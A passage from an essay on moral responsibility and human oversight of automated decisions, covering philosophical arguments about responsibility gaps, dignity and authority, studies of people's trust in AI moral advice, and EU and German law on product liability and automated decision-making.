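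Matthias conceded that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without adequate warnings. But he thought society could no longer do without learning systems. This is plausible for a vehicle exploring Mars, which has to operate on its own because radio signals take too long to arrive. It is much less plausible for software that screens job applications, since firms hired people before they had it.

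The number of people involved supports the claim that nobody else qualifies. Fritz and colleagues list eight candidates: the system, its users, their managers, the organisation, the data scientists, the people who supplied the training data, the software engineers, and the developers of the underlying algorithm. One of their examples is a program that Amazon built to rate job applicants. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates from two women's colleges. Amazon eventually abandoned it.

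If such a program rejected an applicant, almost everyone on the list would have an excuse. The engineers wrote no rule against women, and the recruiters may not have known that their past decisions would become training data. But being unable to predict the rule the program learned does not excuse a manager who used it without comparing its scores for men and women. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) points out that bureaucracies and companies produced this "problem of many hands" long before machines could learn. AI makes it worse by involving more people and making the process harder to understand.

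### Original and derivative decisions

One could try to prevent responsibility gaps by restricting what computers decide. Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, distinguishes original decisions, which require independent thinking, from derivative decisions, which carry out original ones. A sport's governing body makes original decisions when it writes the rules, and referees make derivative ones when they apply them. A university sets its admissions criteria, and tutors decide which applicants meet them.

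Alrawashdeh's main example is a nurse who sorts emergency patients according to a hospital's guidelines. A woman in her early twenties arrives with chest pain. The guidelines put her low in the queue because young women rarely have heart trouble, and she has a heart attack while waiting. Perhaps nobody is responsible, since even the best guidelines will fail some patients. But if the guidelines were flawed, Alrawashdeh thinks the people who wrote them are responsible, because the nurse did his job correctly.

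If a program replaced the nurse, there would still be somebody to hold responsible. But if a program had written the guidelines, Alrawashdeh thinks there would be nobody. Following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, she connects responsibility with attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. A person who punches someone can deserve resentment, but a cat that bites someone cannot. Alrawashdeh argues that a computer could deserve it only if it were conscious and had feelings, because otherwise it could not grasp the full weight of moral reasons. She concludes that only moral agents should make original decisions, even if computers would make them equally well.

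The example makes the nurse's role sound more mechanical than it is. If he saw the woman turn grey and left her at the back of the queue, most people would think he shared the blame, whatever the guidelines required. A program that receives only her age, sex and stated symptoms could not detect the change in her colour. So delegating even a derivative decision may remove a person who would have caught the mistake, although responsibility for the guidelines does not shift.

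Alrawashdeh admits that the line between derivative and original decisions is often blurred, and learning blurs it further. Amazon's program learned a way to rank applicants that was derivative relative to the company's goal of finding skilled ones. But no person had decided that "women's" should count against an applicant, so the program had also introduced a criterion of its own. Treating any decision that serves a human goal as derivative would leave computers almost unrestricted by the rule, while treating every learned criterion as original would prohibit most modern software, including the distillation column's controller.

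A more workable test is whether someone with the relevant authority has examined and adopted the criterion. A program could then draft the hospital's guidelines, as long as doctors who could reject them adopted them as their own. This fits Alrawashdeh's closing recommendation that computers should decide only when the decision traces back to a person willing to take responsibility for it. A signature would not be enough, since a doctor who approves 300 pages of guidelines in ten minutes has not really decided anything about them.

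### Choosing who answers

The doctors in this example become responsible partly because the hospital arranges it that way. Johnson (2014) argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* that human choices, not technical complexity, determine whether a responsibility gap arises. For a gap to exist, people would have to release machines that nobody understands or controls, and then accept that nobody is responsible for them. But a plant can install an opaque controller and still require its technical director to answer for it.

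Johnson regards accountability as a relationship in which one party has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or the public, which can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Laws, professional codes and ordinary expectations create such relationships, and people can adapt them to new machines. People already sometimes hold others responsible for things outside their control. Under strict liability, for example, a manufacturer pays for a harm even if it was not at fault. Johnson concedes that people might choose a future with no human responsibility, but she sees good reasons not to, above all that responsibility keeps pressure on developers to make their products safe.

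She argues convincingly that a gap is not inevitable. But Matthias was also worried about justice, and being able to make somebody answer for a machine does not make it fair to do so. Fairness depends largely on who has to answer and what they have to bear. The technical director chose the controller, could have refused it, and took her job knowing that she would have to answer for such choices. The operator on the night shift may have had forty screens to watch and no authority to shut anything down. The firm could close the gap by naming him as the "responsible supervisor", but that would make him a scapegoat.

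Requiring someone to explain or repair a harm is also easier to justify than blaming them for it. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze compares the makers and users of a system with parents. Parents do not fully control their children, and we don't blame them as though they had done the damage themselves, but we expect them to apologise, explain and put things right. Goetze thinks developers and firms should take responsibility for a program's decisions in the same way, and should replace a program whose decisions they cannot explain. The comparison is arguably too lenient on firms. Unlike a parent, a firm can switch off a program that keeps rejecting the wrong people, and it is to blame if it knows about the problem and keeps using the program.

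### Whether a gap is always a problem

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, explains Tigard's argument as a dilemma. If we can trace a harm to responsible people, there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not an appropriate target for blame either, then nobody deserves blame and it is a mistake to demand a culprit. More controversially, Tigard suggests that some machines might bear some kinds of responsibility.

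This works well for lightning, since nobody thinks our moral practices are incomplete because we cannot blame a storm. It works less well for a firm that replaces its recruiter with a program. An applicant whom the recruiter rejected out of prejudice could have blamed him, but if the program rejects her on the same grounds, she may find nobody to blame. Even if she would be wrong to insist on a culprit, the change leaves her worse off, and we can reasonably ask the firm to justify it.

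Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps can exist but argues that we should sometimes welcome them. He thinks many moral choices are tragic, meaning that two obligations conflict and any choice does some wrong. A doctor who has time to save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, might calculate that saving the younger one preserves more years of life. Danaher follows the philosophers Lisa Tessman and Bernard Williams in holding that this does not cancel what she owed the older one. People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that they were not tragic, by passing them to someone else, or by making them and living with the consequences. Passing them to a machine can spare everyone some of that burden, but only if we accept that nobody is responsible for the outcome.

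Danaher claims only that this is *sometimes* justified, and it would not help with the reactor or the job application, where the machine made a mistake. Even in the hospital, somebody has to choose how the program ranks patients. A committee might do this calmly, months in advance, which is probably better than leaving it to an exhausted doctor. But the committee would then be answerable for the ranking, so most of the benefit would come from moving the responsibility to people better able to bear it rather than removing it.

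### A burned arm and a lost job

Money can make up for the batch ruined in the accident at the plant. If the controller's supplier pays the plant's owner €60,000 plus the cost of the delay, the owner is about as well off as before. Money can also cover the operator's medical bills and lost wages, and courts routinely award damages for pain. Yet he might reasonably feel that something was missing if he received the money but nobody from the plant ever spoke to him.

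*AI and Responsibility* (Kiener, 2024) offers an explanation, using Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver shrugged this off as bad luck, he would wrong the parents again. Kiener argues that a person is morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they took every precaution. The driver owes the parents an acknowledgement and an account of what happened, though the account may be as short as saying that he did his best and failed. Kiener admits that most philosophers do not recognise this as genuine responsibility. He thinks AI leaves us with too many answerable people, not too few. The operator's difficulty may be that eight such people each expect another to call him. The plant could avoid this by deciding before any accident who will call.

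Suppose a recruitment program rejects a well-qualified applicant because it treats the two years she spent caring for her father as a sign of unreliability. The job paid €6,000 a year more than her present one, and one in four people on the shortlist would have got it. Her expected loss is therefore €1,500 a year, and the firm could pay her that. But the payment would not correct the judgement that she is unreliable, and the program might repeat it the next time she applied.

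The operator's burn was a side effect of a technical decision that went wrong, and neither the machine nor anyone else had selected him for injury. The applicant's rejection, by contrast, was the decision itself. The operator mainly wants to know what caused his injury, which an engineer's report can tell him. The applicant wants a justification, as Anna did for her night shifts, and a score of 0.41 against a threshold of 0.5 does not provide it. She would probably also prefer a new review of her application to €1,500, though whether a human has to do that review is a separate question.

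Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four forms of responsibility that AI can weaken, and compensation alone provides none of them:

| Form of responsibility | The burned operator | The rejected applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Did anyone ignore a warning or skip a test? | Did anyone know that the program penalised carers? |
| Moral accountability | Can the engineers explain why they trusted the controller? | Can the recruiter explain why the two years counted against her? |
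| Public accountability | Can the safety inspectorate justify approving the plant? | If the employer is a public body, can it justify using the program? |
| Active responsibility | Who watches for the next fault? | Who checks the rejected applications for mistakes? |

The applicant is also less likely to know that she has been harmed. The operator knows he has a burn, but she receives the same polite message as every other rejected applicant. If the program wrongly rejects 30 people out of 1,000, none of the 30 can tell from the message that their rejection was a mistake. Compensation that depends on victims complaining will therefore miss most of them, unless someone inside the firm looks for these errors.

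### Liability for software in the EU

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, software counts as a product, including AI systems, whether it is built into a machine or supplied over the internet. The main exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Manufacturers are liable for damage caused by defects in their products even if they were not careless, but the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

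A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider any ability of the product to keep learning after release. The manufacturer remains liable for later defects caused by software updates under its control or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. Courts can order it to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the manufacturer then has to rebut it.

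These rules largely avoid the responsibility gap, because they do not require anybody to have foreseen or controlled what the machine did. Foresight still matters in one defence, which lets a manufacturer escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. Member states may restrict this defence. The maker of a learning controller might try to use it after a novel failure, but would have trouble doing so after an ordinary case of reactor overheating, which engineers have long known about.

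Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules cover only products that reach the market after that date. Older products stay under the original 1985 directive. If a state is late, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the new directive against a private manufacturer, though the courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

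The directive covers the operator's burn, since it applies to death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It does not cover the ruined batch, because it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, so the plant's owner would have to rely on its contract with the supplier. It does not help the applicant either, because purely financial loss and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to liability under it. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made it easier to bring claims over discriminatory recruitment software, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The applicant would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination, and would first have to find out why the program rejected her.

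## Whether people are owed a human decision-maker

Suppose the rejected applicant learns why the program turned her down, and the reasons are good. The program is as accurate as the best human recruiter, and the firm answers for its mistakes. She might still object to being judged by a machine. So might a packer fired by a program, a shoplifter sentenced by one to six months in prison, or a patient denied an expensive treatment by one. If the machine decides well and someone is accountable, they need another ground for objecting. They could say that the decision fails to respect their dignity, that it leaves them without reasons they can contest, or that a machine has no authority over them.

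### Dignity and the weight of a decision

The philosopher Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, defends the objection from dignity. Her argument can be set out as follows:

1. Anyone who makes a decision that cuts deep into a person's life owes that person recognition respect, the respect due to people simply as human moral agents.
2. To show this respect, somebody must bear the moral weight of the decision. They must endorse it for this particular person and appreciate what it will do to her life.
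3. Only a moral agent who is also vulnerable can bear that weight.
4. AI systems are not vulnerable, and they are not moral agents of the required kind.
5. Therefore leaving such a decision to an AI system denies the person recognition respect, even if the decision is correct.

Susienka is discussing high-stakes decisions in relationships that already carry duties, such as those between judge and defendant or doctor and patient. A doctor who reads out a program's verdict without adopting it as her own judgment only reports it. Susienka accepts that AI agents pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but they lack self-consciousness, emotions, a body like ours and the vulnerability that gives rise to compassion.

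The premise about vulnerability is the hardest to defend. A program might predict quite accurately that the shoplifter will lose his flat and his daughter's trust if he spends six months in prison. Susienka would say that predicting a loss is different from appreciating it, and that a judge can appreciate it because she could lose such things herself. But a judge who can appreciate the loss may not do so. If she hears 40 cases in a six-hour day, she has nine minutes for each. The shoplifter wants a judge who takes him seriously, and requiring judges to be human does not guarantee him one.

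Critics can also point out that people accept many decisions in which nobody feels the burden of deciding. Tax offices calculate what millions of people owe without an official thinking about any of them. Schools with too many applicants draw lots for places, and many parents consider this the fairest way to choose between children with equal claims, even though no vulnerable being or moral agent makes the choice.

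Susienka can answer the case of lotteries more easily, because a lottery does not judge anyone. A child who loses the draw can still believe that she deserved a place as much as the winners did. A firm that has to cut 40 of 200 jobs could perhaps draw lots among equally qualified workers, but it could not draw lots to decide whether the packer stole from the warehouse. Calculating income tax does not usually involve judging the taxpayer's character either. The argument from dignity is therefore most plausible for decisions that judge someone, for example on whether she is guilty or fit for her job.

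Bureaucracies are a harder case, because officials judge people they have never met, for instance when they score a disability claim from a form. Susienka can reply that claimants often resent this and complain of being treated as a number. On this view, a bureaucratic decision wrongs people in the same way as a machine decision, and people put up with it because they have no choice. The reply is fair, but it weakens the contrast between people and machines. A claimant might reasonably want a program to decide and an official to spend half an hour listening, rather than have the official alone make a rushed decision.

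Susienka also objects that AI systems judge people by statistics about others. She thinks a person deserves a judgement about her own case, and adds that probabilities give no information about an individual. That last claim is too strong, because a patient who learns that 90 out of 100 similar patients survived an operation has learned something relevant to her choice, and human doctors rely on such figures too. The objection is more convincing about punishment. Suppose 60% of shoplifters from one district reoffend, compared with 30% elsewhere, and a sentencing program gives a shoplifter a longer sentence because he lives in that district. The program has punished him partly for what his neighbours did. But a human judge who relied on the same figures would wrong him in the same way, so the objection is to basing sentences on such figures, not to having a machine decide.

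### What deciding does for the decision-maker

Susienka thinks that people who hand over such decisions also damage their own dignity. She draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracies break down when citizens lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. She also cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who argues that in a free society any statement about what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it.

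Suppose the law sets a minimum sentence of six months for theft, however small. A judge who has to impose it on a hungry man for the twentieth time may start to say in public that the law is wrong, whereas a program could impose it 10,000 times without anyone having to face a defendant. This reason for having human judges applies whether or not the defendant feels a lack of recognition, because everyone who lives under a law benefits if somebody notices that it is unjust.

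A table of the program's 10,000 sentences might reveal the injustice sooner, by showing that most of the thefts were of food, but people can put off reading a table more easily than they can avoid a man standing in the same room.

Susienka would allow machines to make some such decisions. She accepts that someone who has suffered repeated bias in human courts may prefer an AI judge, and does not think others should necessarily prevent this. If so, the person may claim or waive a human decision. Susienka concludes that people have a right to one in at least some high-stakes cases, and leaves the choice of cases to public deliberation.

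### Reasons that a person can contest

The argument from reasons does not depend on what a machine can feel:

1. Anyone who imposes a serious burden on a person owes her a justification.
2. She must be able to contest it, by showing that the stated facts are false or that they do not support the decision.
3. Nobody can give such a justification for the decision of an opaque model, because nobody knows what produced it.
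4. Therefore nobody should leave such decisions to an opaque model.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) doubt that software that explains the model's decisions offers an escape from the third premise. One well-known program, LIME, takes a single decision, such as the refusal of a loan, and builds a simple linear model that would have given the same result for that applicant. The applicant receives an explanation based on this simple model. But a linear model fitted to one decision cannot match a nonlinear model everywhere, so another applicant will get a different explanation.

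For example, suppose a bank's model considers only income and calculates

score = (x / 40)²

where x is the applicant's income in thousands of euros. The bank lends if the score is at least 1, so the applicant needs €40,000. Someone who earns €30,000 has a score of about 0.56. A straight line that touches the curve at that point reaches 1 at about €41,700. For someone who earns €20,000, the corresponding line reaches 1 only at €50,000. The two applicants would receive different accounts of the same rule, both of them wrong, and the poorer one might give up although €40,000 would have been enough.

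Babic and his co-authors nevertheless reject the third premise. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which justify the act. An explanation of a decision has to supply the motivating reasons, but a justification needs only normative ones. When an American appeals court reviews a trial, it checks whether there were legal errors and whether the stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover the trial judge's true motivations. Likewise, doctors are justified in recommending paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain.

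Transparency is not enough for trust either. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, otherwise fair rule for allocating donor organs that cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Everyone could understand this rule, and understanding it would make them trust it less. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model they cannot explain if it is reliable and justifiable. They suggest that a model is justifiable if there are acceptable ethical grounds for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms.

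This works well for a hospital's overall policy on kidneys, but less well for the packer. Suppose the program's dismissals are correct in 95 cases out of 100 and its errors fall equally on every group of workers. That may justify using the program, but the packer wants to know whether her own dismissal was a mistake. The firm has to give her reasons specific to her case, such as that her output was below the agreed level for six months and that she ignored two warnings. She can answer that her scanner was broken in March or that the second warning never reached her. Neither she nor the firm has to examine how the model works to have this exchange, but the firm must be willing to reverse the dismissal if its reasons turn out to be bad.

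Sometimes, however, a decision is wrong because of its motivating reason. Suppose 50 workers, ten of them union representatives, have each been late ten times, which the firm's rules treat as sufficient grounds for dismissal. The program dismisses five workers, all of them representatives. Each dismissal has a sound justification when considered alone, but the chance of picking only representatives at random would have been about 1 in 8,400. The workers could discover this by comparing cases, again without inspecting the model, although they would need access to the firm's records.

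The argument from reasons therefore supports a claim to individual reasons and to information about similar cases, but not by itself a claim to a human decision-maker. A human's motives may be just as hard to inspect. For example, a foreman who holds a grudge against a worker can hide it by citing ten late arrivals as the reason for his decision.

People also have to want the reasons. *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (Hüholt, 2026) reports two experiments, with 393 and 492 participants, in which people saw an AI's decision in either a moral dilemma or a matching neutral scenario and could then choose to read an explanation. Many did, but those motivated to defend their existing attitudes were less likely to, especially when the AI had decided against their own judgement. The participants were observers, and a worker who has just lost her job has a much stronger motive to read the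 explanation. The result is more worrying for managers who are supposed to check a program's decisions, because they may avoid an explanation when it could change their minds.

### Authority and authorisation

Competence alone does not give anyone the right to decide for others. The argument from authority applies this point to machines:

1. A decision binds people only if they, or an institution that acts on their behalf, have authorised whoever makes it.
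2. Nobody has authorised a machine to make decisions that bind people.
3. Therefore a machine's decisions do not bind anyone.

One objection is that voters could change this. They already give presidents the power to decide, as Moor noted, and a parliament could pass a law giving legal force to a program's sentences. The program would not have to understand its mandate for its sentences to be binding. Some pension laws already bind the government to the result of a formula that raises payments each year in line with prices.

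This objection succeeds against the claim that machines can never have authority, but the argument still counts against machines that acquire power without anyone having voted for it. Lawyers have an old maxim that a delegate may not delegate further. A judge may not pass sentencing on to her clerk, and by the same reasoning she may not pass it on to a program unless the legislature allows it. In practice, such delegation can happen gradually. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend, was meant to be only one part of a judge's decision, but Susienka writes that it has frequently become a stand-alone tool. If judges routinely follow the score, the program has acquired a power that no legislature debated.

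Voters can authorise only what they have some grasp of. They never know in advance what a new president will decide, so not knowing what a program will decide is not a decisive objection to authorising it. But they can remove a president at the next election, and they could also repeal a law on machine sentencing, as long as there were still people able to take over. If a country used a sentencing program for 20 years and stopped training judges, its citizens would keep the legal power to withdraw the program's authority but would have lost much of the practical ability to do so.

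A further difficulty comes from Dewey's idea of democracy, in which every mature person should take part in forming the values that regulate their common life. Susienka imagines an AI system that examines people's data to work out their interests and preferences, then acts for them. Even if the system got these right, people would contribute only data, and might stop thinking of themselves as responsible for their society. They would then be less prepared to judge whether the system deserved its authority, so an authorisation that was sound at first could become less sound over time.

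Majority consent also has limits. If 60% of voters approve machine sentencing, the law normally binds the other 40%, but most democracies do not let a majority vote away basic rights. The argument from consent therefore depends on the argument from dignity, which was supposed to settle whether people have a basic right to a human judge.

The packer's case is different because workers do not usually elect their managers. The firm's authority to dismiss her comes from her contract and employment law. She may have signed a clause that lets a program make the decision. But if all five warehouses in her town use the same clause, her signature is weak evidence of what she would have accepted given a choice.

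### Distrust of machines in moral matters

All three arguments concern what people have a right to expect, but psychologists and economists have also studied what people accept in practice. In 2018, Min Kyung Lee's *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* compared reactions to managerial decisions made by people and by algorithms. Participants judged the two about equally fair for mechanical tasks such as scheduling. For tasks that seemed to need human skills, such as hiring, they judged the algorithm's decisions less fair and trusted them less.

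Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray published *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* in the same year. According to Hüholt and Szech's *Trusting machines with morality* (2026), the study found widespread aversion to machines deciding moral dilemmas in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the outcome was good. Bigman and Gray traced this aversion to the belief that machines cannot fully think and feel. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because they appeared before millions of people began talking to language models about their personal problems.

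Distrust has not disappeared since then. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, report four studies with a total of 2,604 participants. The first had a final sample of 1,008 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read two dilemmas, gave their own opinion, and then saw what an adviser recommended. The advisers were human experts for half the participants and AI systems for the other half.

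In two of the dilemmas, killing one person was the means of saving others. In one, people hiding from enemy soldiers could smother a crying baby to avoid being found. In the other two dilemmas, a death was a side effect, as when someone on a damaged submarine diverts oxygen from one unconscious person to a larger group. Each participant saw one dilemma of each type. One adviser recommended the sacrifice for the greater good, and the other rejected it because killing is wrong.

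The participants trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones, were less willing to rely on them on other issues, and would have blamed someone more for following an AI's advice. The difference in trust remained after Myers and Everett accounted for how much each participant agreed with the advice. Even people who agreed with an AI adviser expected to agree with it less often in future than with a human, as though its good advice had been luck. Participants also distrusted advisers, whether human or AI, who recommended killing as a means to an end.

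The dilemmas were imaginary, and participants judged each adviser's trustworthiness from one short recommendation. The experiment is still good evidence that the label "AI" lowers people's trust in moral advice, because the human and artificial advisers gave the same reasons.

### Handing over a real donation

Hüholt and Szech, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, asked participants to choose between two charitable donations, each funding a treatment that can save lives. By default, $5 would go to a charity that would buy a mosquito net for one child, but participants could actively switch to a $7 donation that would provide vitamin A for seven children. The researchers carried out the decisions of about one participant in ten. Before choosing, participants could also hand over the decision, in which case they would never learn the result. Some could hand it to another participant, and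 others to an AI about which they were told nothing.

The first experiment had 800 participants, mostly students. When they could hand the decision to another participant, 6.75% did, compared with 17% when they could hand it to an AI. In a version where participants chose which of two donation vouchers to destroy, the rates did not differ significantly.

The second experiment used larger samples from Germany and the United States, chosen to represent the population by age and gender and, in the American case, ethnicity. The paper puts the total for both experiments at 5,639, although the samples it lists add up to 5,643. This time 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.32% to another participant. For some people the donation was real, while others only had to say whether they would delegate an imaginary one:

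| Donation | Delegated to the AI | Delegated to another participant |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 29.74% | 15.93% |
| Imaginary | 25.92% | 20.67% |

When the donation was real rather than imaginary, people were more willing to hand the decision to an AI but less willing to hand it to another person. Hüholt and Szech think the AI gave them a more comfortable way to avoid responsibility. Someone who passes a moral choice to a stranger can hardly claim that the stranger knows better, but may be able to believe that an AI does. In support, participants who could delegate to the AI rated its abilities at an average of 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was imaginary. Those who could delegate to another person instead rated the AI at 2.47 in both cases. People who delegated also reported feeling less responsible, particularly if they had delegated to the AI.

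The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but not strong. A difference of 0.18 points is small, and people who already felt less responsible may have been more inclined to delegate. The reasons participants gave in the first experiment also suggest a different motive. Judging by the percentages, 68 people delegated to the AI and 27 to another participant. Thirteen of the first group and 12 of the second said they wanted to hand over responsibility, so the AI attracted only one more person who admitted this motive. But 30 people said the AI would make a better decision, while only one said so about another participant. Those 30 may have believed it, or they may have given it as a more respectable excuse.

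If participants believed the AI would be wiser than another participant, they had little reason to. It was a neural network that the researchers had trained to imitate the choices of many participants who decided for themselves.

### How the results fit together

The Karlsruhe results are compatible with those of Myers and Everett, partly because Myers and Everett compared the AI with a trained expert, whereas Hüholt and Szech compared it with a random stranger. If people trust an ethics expert most, an AI less and a stranger least, they would rate the AI below the expert in one study and choose it over the stranger in the other. Even with a real donation at stake and an AI available, about 70% of people in Karlsruhe also kept the decision for themselves.

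The participants' roles also differed. Someone who has to make a painful choice has a reason to hand it over that an observer lacks. Hüholt and Szech cite a study by Freisinger and Schneider about an imaginary layoff, in which people deciding on their own behalf were more inclined to delegate to an AI than people deciding for someone else. In interviews, they mainly wanted relief from responsibility. People affected by the layoff preferred a human, at least when the decider was acting on their own behalf. A manager might therefore welcome a dismissal program because it relieves her of responsibility, and her workers might object to it for the same reason.

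Attitudes also depend on the machine's task. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) distinguish making a moral decision from upholding a rule that others have already settled, such as checking suppliers for a clothing company that has banned forced labour. Across five studies, consumers rated AI more highly than people in the second role because they thought it had no ulterior motives. A human inspector might take a bribe or want to please the sales department. Like Lee's results on scheduling, this suggests that people are more comfortable with a machine when the standard is already clear.

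Even people affected by a decision may prefer a machine if they fear bias. Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?* reports an experiment in which pairs of players earned money from three tasks and a person or an algorithm then redistributed it. Beforehand, 64% of participants preferred the algorithm, but afterwards people were generally happier with human decisions, regardless of how fair the decisions were. People may think mostly about the risk of an unfair judge until they receive a decision, when they also react to how it feels to have a machine settle their pay.

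In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap and Bosse (2025) doubt that people have a general dislike of algorithms. In three experiments, 841 participants chose between human and algorithmic decision-makers that offered different amounts of control and different benefits. Both affected their choices, and their relative importance differed between financial and romantic decisions. For instance, an investor may give up some control for a higher return but refuse to let a program choose her partner, however good its matches are. If that is right, the survey question of whether people want machines to make decisions has no single answer.

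### Acceptance and legitimacy

These findings don't settle the philosophical dispute. The demand for a human decision-maker could be justified even if people were glad to hand moral decisions to machines, and a firm could have the right to impose machine decisions even if people hated the idea.

In the Karlsruhe experiments, the people who accepted the AI were not those its decision would affect. The children who might receive a net or vitamin A had no say. Likewise, a manager's willingness to use a dismissal program is not evidence that her workers have authorised it. People can also accept something because of a false belief, as those in Karlsruhe did if they thought the AI knew more than the participants it had learned from. Even widespread, well-informed agreement does not make a decision right. Susienka quotes the ethicist John Harris's observation that a preference for killing one person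 rather than another does not become moral because millions share it.

People's rejection of a decision-maker is just as inconclusive. A court does not lose its authority because the defendant it convicts rejects it. Patients once refused treatment by women doctors, but this did not make those doctors less qualified or less entitled to practise. Some distrust of machines may be similar prejudice, for example when someone dismisses an AI's good advice as a fluke without knowing its record.

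What people accept matters to each argument in a different way. If the packer is entitled to reasons, she is still entitled to them when other people would rather not read theirs. The argument from dignity gives more weight to her own attitude, since Susienka would let people choose an AI judge, but one person's choice does not waive anyone else's claim. The consent of the people bound by a decision is central to the argument about authority, although a favourable opinion is not consent. Susienka mentions a 2021 poll in which over half of the Europeans surveyed supported replacing some legislators with AI. She thinks this should prompt people to ask how far distrust of one another has led them to that view. The respondents did not give any machine power by answering, since voters would first have to decide which powers to transfer, under what limits and how to take them back.

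## How law and human review divide decisions

Legislatures have begun to decide which powers machines may have, and they use different criteria. In Germany, a public authority may fully automate a decision only if the law leaves it no choice about the outcome. Under EU data-protection law, the criterion is how seriously the decision affects a person, and under EU machinery law it is whether the machine can injure anyone. Recent employment laws focus on the human role, usually by requiring someone to oversee the software or make the final decision.

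### Decisions that leave nothing to choose

Section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, governs the automation of administrative acts, which are an authority's binding decisions in particular cases, such as permits and fee notices. Under the wording in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an act may be automated only if another legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Discretion is a choice between lawful outcomes, as when police may either break up an unregistered demonstration or let it continue. A margin of judgement is leeway in applying a vague term, as when examiners decide whether an answer is "satisfactory", and courts review such decisions only to a limited extent.

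Broadcasting fees are a typical use of fully automated decisions. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* allows a regional broadcaster to issue fee notices fully automatically, but only where the broadcaster has no discretion or margin of judgement. The fee for a home is fixed, so a program, like a clerk, needs only the address and the payments received.

This resembles Moor's distinction between clear and fuzzy standards, but section 35a depends on how much legal freedom an authority has, not on how hard the question is. German authorities must ban a trader who is "unreliable" from doing business if the public needs this protection. It can be very hard to say whether a trader is unreliable, but German courts treat the question as having one correct answer and review the authority's decision on it in full, so the authority has no margin of judgement. The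 second condition would therefore not stop a program from closing someone's business, and the first would stop it only if no legislature had permitted it.

In other cases, the condition may be too strict. An authority with discretion often treats ordinary cases alike, and some administrative lawyers argue that a program could apply that settled practice unless a case has special circumstances. Tax and social law already work roughly this way. Guckelberger (2024) explains in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* that they allow full automation if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. German taxpayers can supply such a reason by writing in the free-text field of their return. Someone whose circumstances do not fit the form can therefore have a person read their return without proving that the program made a mistake.

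### Decisions with serious effects

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This covers a program that dismisses a packer but not one that controls a furnace. Anna's shifts are harder to classify because a single night shift probably does not affect her seriously enough, but a year of them might, even though the program assigned each one separately.

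A firm may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

The word "solely" makes the rule easier to evade, because a firm could have an employee click "approve" and claim that a human had decided. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected such a defence in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software detected suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not satisfied that their part had been much more than symbolic.

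Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice closed another route around Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan and sells this score to banks. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed only the general method, citing trade secrets, and argued that the bank had made the decision. But the bank did not know how the score was calculated, so the applicant could not get an explanation from either. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

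The ruling matters for any employer that buys scores for job applicants and has a manager sign the rejections. It does not specify how much reliance counts as "strong". Managers who follow 97 out of 100 recommendations may be deferring to the software, or the recommendations may be good. A court could learn more from an experiment in which managers judged the same files with and without the scores. If reversing a score usually reversed their decision, the software would in practice be deciding.

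In 2025, the same court held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a refused mobile phone contract, that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data. Telling them how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but giving them a complicated formula is not.

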